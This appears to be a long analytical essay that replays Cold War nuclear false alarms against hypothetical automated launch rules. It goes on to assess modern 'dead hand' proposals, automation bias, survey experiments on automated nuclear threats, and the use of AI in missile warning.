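|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | The computers predicted no impact | Require a predicted impact |
| "Missile" from Cuba, 1962 | Nothing exploded at the predicted time | Wait for an explosion |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Forecasters identified the sun as the likely cause | Check jamming against observations of the sun |
| Mount Hebo radar, 1979 | No second radar confirmed the track | Require a second sensor |
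| Simulated attack, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Read the sensors directly |
| Chip fault, June 1980 | The sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed | Read the sensors directly |
| Satellite alarm, 1983 | Few missiles, an unproven system and no obvious reason for an attack | Require radar confirmation or hundreds of missiles |

In five of the seven cases, officers relied on a fact that equipment could have sent to a machine. The solar storm would have been harder for a machine to handle, because a designer would have had to think of connecting it to solar observations. In 1983 a rule could have treated a small number of missiles as suspicious, as Petrov did, but his sense of how far to trust a new system would have been much harder to program.

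A machine with the right rule would also have been quicker. On 3 June 1980, the conference ended almost half an hour after NORAD first reported that no sensor had detected anything. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles a few minutes before the conference ended, although the report does not appear to have come from any sensor or command post. A program that required a sensor report would have rejected the warning as soon as the first numbers appeared.

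Podvig, who wrote that reconstruction, thinks that no conference was necessary on 3 or 6 June if the official accounts are right. He also finds it hard to justify SAC's second alert. He mainly concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". If an operator cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, having one there is little help.

The officers' defenders can reply that the conference in June 1980 brought more experienced people into the discussion and that starting the bombers' engines was a reversible precaution, so neither step meant moving closer to a launch. This explains the first few minutes better than it explains the decision to raise the conference to a higher level after NORAD had rejected the data.

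People also caused several of the alarms, including the Soviet demonstration of 1978 and the switch error of March 1980. Chatham House quotes James Kowalski, a US Air Force general, as saying that the greatest risk to his force was "doing something stupid". Automating the launch decision would have removed the people who caught such mistakes without preventing the mistakes themselves, which happened before that decision.

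### Automation bias

Keeping a person in the decision helps only if that person is willing to reject the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, can make an operator act on a false alarm. It can also make an operator do nothing because no alarm has sounded, even though the system may be unable to detect the problem.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports evidence from aviation, medicine and the nuclear field that even highly accurate systems lead experts to check less for themselves and consider fewer explanations, which makes them less likely to notice when the system fails. The paper is about safety review, where experts work under different conditions from officers facing a missile warning. In a closer military example, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human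 operators were supervising them.

The June 1980 alarms offer some evidence of the same bias. Officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, yet for several minutes they gave more weight to a display of random numbers, partly because of SAC's standing instructions. An officer who always accepted the display would have acted much like a machine following the message rule, only slightly later.

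Automation bias also means that better equipment could weaken human judgement. Petrov doubted the satellite system partly because it was new, and he might have believed the same alarm from a system that had worked perfectly for ten years. If a system produced one serious false alarm a year and officers rejected 99 per cent of them, they would accept one about once a century. If engineers then cut false alarms by four-fifths, but officers came to trust the system and rejected only 90 per cent, they would accept one about every fifty years. These figures are invented, but they show how a more reliable system could lead to more mistaken decisions.

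Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experience with AI systems may reduce the bias over time. Frequent false alarms gave warning officers this kind of experience, but a system that rarely failed would give them little practice in recognising its failures. Exercises with simulated faults could provide that practice, as long as the simulations were kept off the live system.

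Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, notes in Breaking Defense (2025) that self-driving cars still make occasional fatal errors despite having abundant real-world data to learn from, and that nobody has comparable data on nuclear attacks. Officers during the Cold War had the same problem as machines, because none had ever seen a real attack and learned how it differed from a false alarm.

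### Could designers have foreseen every failure?

Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether a checklist could cover every scenario, or whether operators should weigh it against their own judgement. They left the question open, though Podvig thinks they were sceptical that a checklist could cover everything. An automatic system needs a complete checklist, or at least a safe response to anything its designers have not anticipated.

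If designers had responded to each false alarm by adding a rule that would have prevented it, the new rule would still have failed to stop the next one. After the moon alarm of 1960, they might have required a predicted impact, but the false report from Moorestown in 1962 gave a place and time. They might then have required at least three missiles, but the simulated attack of 1979 showed 1,400. Keeping simulations off NORAD's main computer would have prevented a repeat of that error, but not the chip fault of 1980, which arose in the communications equipment. They might then have required a report directly from a sensor, but the satellite alarm of 1983, which occurred in the Soviet system rather than the American one, would have met that requirement if the machine accepted a single type of sensor.

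A broader rule requiring satellites and radars to detect the same attack independently would have done better. It would have excluded most of these errors without anyone having to predict the particular fault. This is the best argument for rules, because such a rule is based on the physics of a missile launch rather than a list of past mistakes. But the system would still need separate connections to the sensors and a way to distinguish an attack from a harmless missile flight.

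People also failed to solve some problems they had foreseen. The Pentagon refused to pay for the separate test computer that NORAD wanted, the Soviet precautions against reflected sunlight failed, and NORAD's new software did not catch the chip fault when it returned.

Some safety measures also created new problems, as NORAD's filler messages did in 1980. Podvig says nuclear command systems are vulnerable to "normal accidents", in which parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody predicted. Such accidents are especially dangerous in a tightly coupled system, where one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. An automatic launch system would have coupled warnings and launches more tightly.

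Podvig suggests that in June 1980 it might have helped to give officers a checklist option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this." Designers could similarly have programmed a machine to do nothing when the data did not fit an expected pattern. It would then have rejected the erratic numbers of June 1980. But it might also have rejected data from a real attack, which could have looked unfamiliar too, particularly if the attacker had damaged the sensors.

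Podvig therefore puts less weight on the technology than on the assumptions behind the procedures. Officers who expect an attack at any minute will write checklists that favour a rapid response, and the same expectation will influence their judgement. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might feed false data into the system to cause confusion. If officers had trained for that possibility, even obvious nonsense on a display could have looked like the start of an attack.

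### The limits of the counterfactual

Replaying the false alarms with a machine in place of the officers, and nothing else changed, probably overstates the number of launches. Designers who knew that a computer could start a nuclear war would have had a much stronger reason to separate test data from live data. The Pentagon might also have funded the test computer. These changes would have mattered most under the message rule, because simulated attacks could satisfy it.

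Designers could also have run the machine for a trial period without connecting it to the missiles. This would probably have exposed the moon problem, which appeared in the Thule radar's first week, but rare faults would have been harder to find. If a fault occurred once every ten years on average, a one-year trial would have had about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Once the machine was connected, its first mistake would have been a launch order, so designers could not have counted on learning from it.

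People would have changed their behaviour around such a machine. Operators might have handled tests more carefully, and each country might have given clearer notice of its missile launches, which would have reduced the danger. But leaders who feared a surprise attack might also have shortened the machine's delays or accepted weaker evidence during a crisis. NORAD reportedly gave more weight to ambiguous signs in a crisis, which suggests that this was a realistic possibility.

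Missing records are a reason to raise the estimate. NORAD did not record communications faults before June 1980, and Sagan found false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis that the official report had left out. Podvig notes that secrecy and the lack of systematic accounts make it hard to know what the Soviet military learned from its mistakes. Officers may have dismissed many alarms so quickly that nobody recorded them. Each of these would count as another success for human judgement, and some would have triggered an automatic system.

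Each replay assumes that history reached that alarm unchanged, so the launches in separate replays cannot be added up to give the number of mistaken launches that one machine would have ordered over the whole Cold War. A launch in 1960 would have changed everything that followed, including the warning systems and perhaps the countries that operated them, and the simulated attack of 1979 might never have happened.

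The surviving evidence also makes people look more reliable than they may have been, because all the known alarms ended without nuclear war. If ten alarms seriously tested the officers and leaders, and they had a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake each time, they would still have had a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Even by ordinary statistics, ten successes would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If a failure would have left nobody to study the question, the successes would be still weaker evidence, because anyone able to study it would find a perfect record whatever the failure rate. A war in 1960 might well have left historians alive to study it, so the record is probably some evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than ten ordinary successes.

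The same selection makes the two-sensor rule look safer. A false alarm that appeared on both satellites and radars would also have been the most likely to convince officers and leaders. If such an alarm had led to war, it would be missing from the record of alarms that ended peacefully.

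## If a machine had launched by mistake, would a war have followed?

A large American launch in response to the false alarms of 1979 or 1980 would very probably have led to nuclear war. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating protected against false alarms, but it would not have prevented retaliation against a real launch. A launch of one or two missiles might not have led to war, because Soviet leaders might have taken it for an accident. If both countries had used automatic systems that launched before impact, the other country's system would have correctly detected a mistaken launch, and people would have had only minutes to intervene.

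### How large the launch would have been

A machine would have carried out an attack that planners had prepared in advance, so the American war plan gives some idea of how large the attack would have been. In March 1977 Brzezinski asked the Pentagon how it would conduct a nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs then developed exercises called Ivory Item, in which senior officials rehearsed a Missile Attack Conference by telephone. Briefing papers for the exercises and documents on launch under attack describe the main options.

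| Option | Intended for | What is known of its size and targets |
|---|---|---|
| Launch under attack, from October 1979 | Warning of an attack | Minuteman missiles only, aimed at Soviet silos and some conventional military targets |
| Major Attack Option 1, minimum version | Surprise attack | Spared the Soviet government, to permit negotiations, and tried to limit deaths |
| Major Attack Option 1, complete version | Surprise attack | A larger attack that apparently included the Soviet government |
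| Five Selected Attack Options | A mounting crisis | Not disclosed |
| Limited Nuclear Options | A particular political situation | Smaller strikes |

The National Security Archive estimates that the major options probably involved hundreds of warheads, and possibly well over a thousand. The size of the launch-under-attack option is not public. McNamara had settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In the early 1970s, a State Department intelligence official suggested answering a Soviet attack with 200 to 300 of them.

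A machine could have been limited to one or two missiles, but that would have defeated its purpose, because the missiles left in their silos would still have been at risk. The smallest strike options were also poorly suited to a machine. Odom thought that preparing them was useful practice for the staff but did not give a President real choices. He cared more about how quickly SAC could prepare a small strike to fit the political guidance of the moment.

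A very small launch would therefore more likely have come from a fault, or from a machine connected to only part of the force. Such a launch would also have been easier early in the missile age. In October 1962 the Air Force told Kennedy that the first Minuteman complex, in Montana, could launch all twenty of its missiles in thirty seconds once it reached normal alert.

### Could anyone have stopped the missiles?

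If a machine had acted on the loss of contact in November 1961, then once the lines reopened four minutes later, officers could have recalled any bombers it had launched, but not any ICBMs.

Officers might have had time to cancel the order before the missiles left their silos. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed fifteen minutes for transmitting and executing an order, including eleven for the launch crews. They wrote that Air Force doctrine set this eleven-minute interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the crews were ready. On that timetable, the officers who rejected the simulated attack of November 1979 within six minutes could still have stopped the launch. They would have been too late on Blair's figure of three minutes, and designers would presumably have made an automatic system at least that fast.

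Controllers can destroy a test missile in flight. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III destroyed during test launch* describes an unarmed missile that developed a fault after leaving Vandenberg in California. Range officials there sent a command that destroyed it over the Pacific. Armed missiles probably could not be destroyed this way, because American planners called them "irrecallable" and an enemy would have had good reason to steal a destruct signal.

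### The agreements on nuclear accidents

The U.S. and Soviet governments had both recognised that an accident might start a war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that, despite elaborate precautions, a malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised action could start one. Under the agreement, each country would notify the other of such emergencies, normally over the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow.

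A protocol signed in Geneva on 30 September 1976 made the messages faster to send. Each one was a code word and a number that stood for a longer text both governments already held. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

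| Situation | Meaning of the message |
|---|---|
| 1 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident has occurred, possibly involving a nuclear detonation |
| 2 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please clarify |
| 3 | We have detected interference with our warning systems or their communications; please clarify |
| 4 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone wrong and may fly beyond our territory |
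| 5 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident; please clarify |
| 6 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we do not want you to misinterpret our actions |

No code was written for a nuclear-armed missile already on its way to the other country. The definition of the fourth code excludes this case. A President could have used the first or sixth code, but would have needed a longer message to say how many missiles were coming, where they would land and that no more would follow.

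### Was there time to explain?

The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, which Brzezinski had requested, says a message of two or three sentences could reach the Moscow terminal within five minutes of the President's approval. The Pentagon did not know how the Soviets then got messages to General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev, but experience suggested that they did so very quickly.

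The table applies this figure to a machine that launched as soon as false data appeared on SAC's display. It assumes that the order takes three minutes to carry out, that the flight takes 30 minutes, and that the President approves an apology as soon as American officers reject the warning. It also uses Korobushin's figure of 14 minutes between confirmation by Soviet radar and the first impact.

| Event | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
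|---|---|---|
| Machine orders the launch | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Missiles leave their silos | 3 | 3 |
| American officers reject the warning | 6 | 15 |
| Earliest message reaches Moscow | 11 | 20 |
| Soviet radars establish the trajectories | 19 | 19 |
| First warheads land | 33 | 33 |

In both cases a message could have arrived before the warheads, and in 1979 it could have arrived before the radars had confirmed the attack. But these are best cases. When Carter first joined an Ivory Item exercise, in October 1977, more than twenty people were on the line, most of whom he had never met. Earlier that autumn, the Secretary of Defense had been unable to get the participants onto a secure call at all.

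The launch would also have changed how American officers judged the warning. Senior officials would have got on the telephone faster after hearing that hundreds of Minuteman missiles had launched than they did over a strange display, but some of them might have taken the launch as proof that the attack was real.

A Soviet mistake could have taken longer to explain. The Department of Defense reported that messages from Moscow arrived in Russian and that translating an official one had taken about ten minutes. A code number would have avoided that delay, but any details that followed would still have needed translation. The Pentagon told Carter in 1977 that he would have 17 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack and little more than five minutes' warning of a submarine attack.

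Sending the message quickly would not have made it believable, because a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same apology to delay retaliation. Soviet leaders would have looked for other evidence, such as whether American bombers had stayed on the ground. If the President had named the targets in advance, they could have checked his claim, but only against the radar tracks or the explosions themselves.

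The two governments' quarrel over the November 1979 false alarm, in which nobody launched a missile, suggests how little they trusted each other. Five days after the alarm, Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message through the Soviet ambassador, calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and the National Security Archive reports that Moscow found the reply unsatisfactory. While Brzezinski and the Pentagon were preparing that reply, Shulman commented on it, asking whether Washington would not be concerned if a similar Soviet alert had sent a dozen aircraft into the air.

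The United States and the Soviet Union later set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a further channel for urgent messages. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue that the centres have proved useful, but acknowledge that their contribution is hard to measure. No one has had to use them to explain a nuclear missile in flight.

### The Soviet decision

Soviet leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, and Podvig stresses that retaliation was not automatic even then. The United States would therefore have had longer than the missiles' flight time to explain that the launch was a mistake.

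That patience would have helped little after a large launch. Odom had criticised the launch-under-attack option for aiming at empty Soviet silos, since a real Soviet attack would have emptied them. After a false alarm the silos would still have been full, so the same strike would have looked like an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. The missiles were not accurate enough for that attempt to succeed, so Soviet leaders would have had both a reason and the means to retaliate.

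American officials expected them to use those means. Odom warned that the option could provoke a "major Soviet response". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Carter administration's targeting study found that the planned ICBM strikes would kill so many people that the Soviets would probably retaliate against American cities. Kissinger had estimated in 1975 that the Minuteman force alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties, though he was describing the force's capability rather than this particular option.

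Soviet leaders would have had reason not to retaliate, because American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed whatever remained of their country. But they would have had to accept the American explanation that the launch was a mistake after hundreds of nuclear explosions on their territory. If the machine had carried out the complete version of Major Attack Option 1, many of the people who could have accepted that explanation might have been dead.

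Washington would also have faced a decision while the missiles were in the air. If it expected retaliation no matter what it said, it might have launched a larger attack to limit the damage. Odom pointed out that a major attack ordered a few minutes after the first would lose many warheads to the blast and radiation from the earlier explosions. This gave the President a practical reason to wait, but if he attacked anyway, he would have lost any hope of presenting the first launch as a mistake.

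War would have been easiest to avoid if only one missile had launched. Soviet leaders might have taken it for an accident, according to Khromov, the former Soviet official, in his 2002 interview with Podvig. This is one man's judgement, and it leaves open how much they would have tolerated. A single missile could have caused several explosions if it carried independently targeted warheads, and a hit on a remote silo would have been easier to forgive than a hit on Moscow. The hotline could have made a real difference in this case, because the launch of only one missile would have supported the American explanation.

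### When both sides are automatic

If an American machine had launched on the false messages of 1979, Soviet satellites with a view of the missile fields would have detected hundreds of hot plumes, and radars would have tracked hundreds of warheads. The two-sensor rule protects best against false alarms, but both of these reports would have been correct, so a Soviet machine following the rule would have launched in response to the American mistake.

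The risk of war would then have depended on both machines together. If the American machine launches by mistake *r₁* times a year and the Soviet machine *r₂* times, and each always responds to the other, then:

mistaken wars per year ≈ r₁ + r₂

If one machine makes a mistake every 20 years on average and the other every 1,000 years, together they make 0.051 mistakes a year, which means a war about every 20 years. Making the better machine ten times safer would barely change that rate. If people controlled the response instead and retaliated in half of all cases, wars would happen half as often.

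A Soviet two-sensor machine would have launched about 19 minutes after the American one, when its radars confirmed the missiles' trajectories. At best, an American message would have arrived eight minutes before the Soviet launch in November 1979 and one minute after it in June 1980. Even eight minutes would have helped only if someone in Moscow believed the message and could switch the machine off. A Soviet machine relying on satellites alone would have launched before any message arrived. The American warning system would then have detected a real Soviet attack, which would have seemed to confirm the false alarm that started the exchange.

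A Soviet machine following the detonation rule might have broken this chain, because the rule required the loss of the leadership as well as detonations. If the American launch had spared Moscow and communications had survived, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to retaliate. But an attack on the government could have met both conditions.

Some Soviet officials thought rapid launch could be stabilising. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed a Soviet institute for the study of the United States, told the American official Helmut Sonnenfeldt that there was little reason to worry about attacks on silos, because each side would launch the missiles in its silos as soon as it received a warning. Neither could then gain by striking first. Sonnenfeldt replied that such a posture endangered stability. At the arms control talks the following year, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith,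 asked whether governments should launch on the "possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. Automatic systems on both sides would have reduced the danger of a deliberate attack, as Arbatov argued, but increased the danger of a launch in error, which was Smith's concern.

Two such machines could also have begun reacting to each other before any launch. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a defence official did not assure them that this wouldn't happen, and said he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones. If each machine had lowered its launch threshold whenever the other country raised its alert level, a false alarm in one could have made the other more likely to launch on its next error.

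## Do today's proposals for automated retaliation escape the lesson of the false alarms?

The best-known modern proposal does not escape the lesson of the false alarms. It would let an American AI system launch on its own assessment of incoming missiles, and false data about incoming missiles filled the command posts' displays in 1979 and 1980. A system that waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership would have ignored every documented false alarm, but it could not launch missiles before they were destroyed in their silos. Using automation to make nuclear threats more believable is also dangerous, because the threat works best when nobody can call it off.

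### The case for an American "dead hand"

The current debate began in August 2019 with *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence. They argue that new weapons are reducing the time a President would have to respond to an attack. They quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could fly low, take indirect routes and destroy parts of the command network before anyone noticed them.

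If an enemy believed that such an attack would kill the President or cut him off, American submarines would deter less than expected from their numbers, because nobody might be left to order them to fire. An automatic system would make retaliation certain and so remove the reason to attack. It would also give a President time to choose his responses in advance, instead of a few minutes under attack.

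Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would detect an attack, select one of these approved responses and order it. They stress that it would go far beyond Perimeter, because it would base the response on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The name "dead hand" is misleading because Perimeter was designed to wait for explosions and the loss of the leadership, whereas the American system would follow the message rule unless its designers made it wait for matching reports from different sensors.

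An automated system might not have time to wait for reports from a second type of sensor. In Marsh's figures from the 1980s, those reports would arrive between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after a launch. Modern sensors may be faster, but a machine responding to a missile that arrives in six minutes would probably have to act on the first report it received. Shorter warning times strengthen the argument for automation, but they also reduce the evidence the machine can collect before it launches.

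The new weapons are also hard to detect. Even the fastest computer can't respond to a cruise missile that no sensor has picked up, and more sensitive sensors would cause more false alarms.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge some of these difficulties. AI "is no panacea", they write, and would relieve the shortage of time only to a small degree. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can fight repeated nuclear wars to train a machine. They also set out three alternatives:

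- The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as mobile missiles.
- It could attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack.
- It could station weapons close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little warning and a reason to negotiate.

The first alternative is essentially ride-out, which Odom favoured after the alarms of 1980. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that they cared less about which option the government chose than about the shortage of time. They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

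Critics responded quickly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the objections of Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, centered on the danger of an accidental launch. O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

### What would launching early gain?

A more general objection applies to any launch before impact, whether a machine or a President orders it. In *Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article written after the US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it launches early. If the alarm is false, waiting will reveal the mistake, while launching will start a war. The option to launch early therefore makes a launch more likely only when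 the alarm is false.

This reasoning holds only if enough missiles survive an attack. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, running each of four scenarios 10,000 times. They assumed that no Russian missile would fail and that no explosion would disrupt the warheads arriving after it. When Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, about 205 American missiles survived. When it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, about 102 survived. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles and hundreds more for its bombers.

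Montoya and Kemp argue that those 102 missiles could do the same job as the original 400. By their count, a launch on warning would use 300 missiles against Russian silos and bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, the United States would have little reason to hit the empty silos, so it could use all 102 missiles on the targets originally assigned to 100. The comparison is less exact for a smaller attack, because Russia would still have loaded silos, though more American missiles would also survive to target them.

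Lowther and McGiffin could accept these numbers and still disagree with Montoya and Kemp, who assume that the United States would retaliate after a real attack. A strike that killed the leadership might prevent anyone from giving the order. In that case, launching early would change the outcome of a real attack too.

That is an argument for making sure someone can order retaliation after the leaders are dead, which doesn't require launching on warning. A surviving officer with delegated authority or a machine following the detonation rule could give the order after the explosions. Only a government determined to fire its silo missiles before they are hit would need a machine that acts on warning, and the simulations suggest that such a government would gain little.

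The need for a backup also differs between countries. The interview in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

Montoya and Kemp also doubt that the two-sensor rule is safe enough. Satellites and radars can confirm that a missile is flying, but not that it carries an armed nuclear warhead. Russia has tested unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps armed missiles in silos, so an accidental launch from there could be harmless. An enemy could also blind the satellites with lasers. The United States would then have to give up early launch or rely on radar alone, just when it had reason to suspect an attack.

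One of their historical examples is weaker. They write that NORAD received sensor warnings on 9 November 1979, but Brown's account shows that the satellites and radars detected no attack.

Another of their examples is a fault that no launch rule would have prevented. On 10 January 1984, the guidance computer of a Minuteman III missile malfunctioned, and its crew received a message that the missile was beginning its launch sequence by itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk of launch.

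### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a government could also automate its weapons to get its way in a crisis. The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this possibility in survey experiments. They reported the experiments in a preprint, *Out of the Loop* (2025), and published the final version as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

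A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone had programmed it to consider the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating the threat to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver without a wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

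The experiments used a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The table shows how responses to the two threats differed.

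| Survey | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Expectation of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher | Higher, but not statistically significant | Higher |
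| 117 British Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. The MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat, although they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the system making the decision. Retreat may also have seemed easier to justify to voters. The effect was small. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18.

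In their August article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude meaningful but modest. They put the effect on the public's belief at over 13 points, presumably from the second survey, since the first found 12.3. They also say a real threat might be less convincing than the one in the experiments, where British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would be very unlikely to share its source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and if automation gave it an advantage, it would have a reason to bluff. But a threat might work even if its target only suspected that the system existed.

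The automatic system in the experiments follows the message rule, with an even lower threshold than a Cold War system would have had, because it responds to conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. Military aircraft take off every day for ordinary reasons, so the system would have to identify which ones were on their way to fight. It would have to do this during a war, when aircraft would be flying constantly and operators would have little time to correct a mistake.

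An override would make the system safer, but might also make the threat less convincing, because the other side could hope that Putin would use it. Respondents to the first survey read that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second survey, partly because a real system might well have an override. In the second survey, the public's greater willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that safety and credibility conflict, because the MPs also read the softer wording and were still more willing to back down.

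Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of a malfunction may even help the government making the threat, because a country that expects an accident has another reason to give in. That government would then have less incentive to persuade its adversary that the system is safe. Schwartz and Horowitz strongly oppose building such a system and advise NATO countries to prepare for an adversary that builds one.

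### An AI in Petrov's place

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, claims that the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. Whether that is true depends on what the AI would have controlled.

The claim is right if the system had controlled the missiles and launched on satellite data alone (the single-sensor rule), without requiring more than five incoming missiles or waiting for an explosion. It is wrong under the two-sensor rule or the detonation rule.

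If the AI had only taken over Petrov's job, it would have assessed the alarm and reported to headquarters. An AI that wrongly confirmed the attack would have made the night more dangerous, but according to Podvig, the leaders would still have waited for explosions. The claim is therefore a much stronger objection to automatic launch on satellite data than to AI in a warning centre.

A modern AI system might also reach Petrov's conclusion. Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of that night and of his reasoning that nobody starts a war with five missiles. If a model repeated that reasoning, it would be little evidence of how the model would handle an alarm that nobody had written about.

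### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

Using AI to check warnings is a more modest idea than letting it launch missiles, and some of the work has begun. Agahi (2026) describes several uses in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was a missile. Other software could compare a heat source with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for patterns in sensor readings that indicate a fault. The Cold War false alarms suggest where each method would help.

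| Use of AI | An alarm it might have caught | An alarm it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a tracked object by its movement and shape | Moonrise, 1960 | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |
| Comparing heat with known missile signatures | Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Soviet training launch, March 1980 |
| Looking for signs of faulty equipment | Chip fault, June 1980 | Simulated attack, November 1979 |

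The Norwegian rocket and the Soviet training missiles were real, so correctly detecting them would not have settled whether an attack was under way. Agahi argues that current systems may likewise detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

The simulated attack of 1979 presents a different problem. Because no nuclear missile attack has taken place, engineers would have to train an AI partly on simulations. The better it learned to recognise a simulated attack, the more confidently it might have treated the false data on NORAD's displays that morning as a real attack. Engineers could mark simulated data to prevent this, but the mark would have to remain in place after a mistake like the one that put the data into the live system.

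Even a large reduction in false alarms would not make automatic launch safe. If AI eliminated nine out of ten false Threat Assessment Conferences without missing any real attacks, the rate would fall from 2.3 to 0.23 a year. If a real attack came once a century, the chance that such a warning was real would rise from 0.4 to about 4 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, AI would have to eliminate all but about one in 2,000 false conferences. The same nine-in-ten reduction would help a human officer, who would have far fewer alarms to investigate.

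AI could also make existing safeguards less independent. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources to find connections that analysts might miss. This could help officers understand an ambiguous warning. But if one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a two-sensor machine relying on its conclusions would no longer have two independent reports.

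False intelligence is another possible source of error. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought it had "almost started a war". It is not known exactly how the analyst used AI, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed to the error.

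This was not a missile warning, but a similar error could affect one. According to Blair, NORAD counted strategic intelligence as evidence alongside its sensors, so one faulty sensor would have been enough to corroborate an AI-assisted report that wrongly described an enemy's preparations.

A Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, could have contributed to such an error. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board, write that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. In their account, the resulting bias contributed to the scare of late 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

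An attacker could also create a false alarm deliberately by breaking into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which military officers, officials and academics played through a tense crisis. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. An automatic launch system would give a third country, or a terrorist group, a much stronger reason to look for such a weakness, because false data alone could start a war.

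### Policy on human control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, in a political statement rather than a treaty, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

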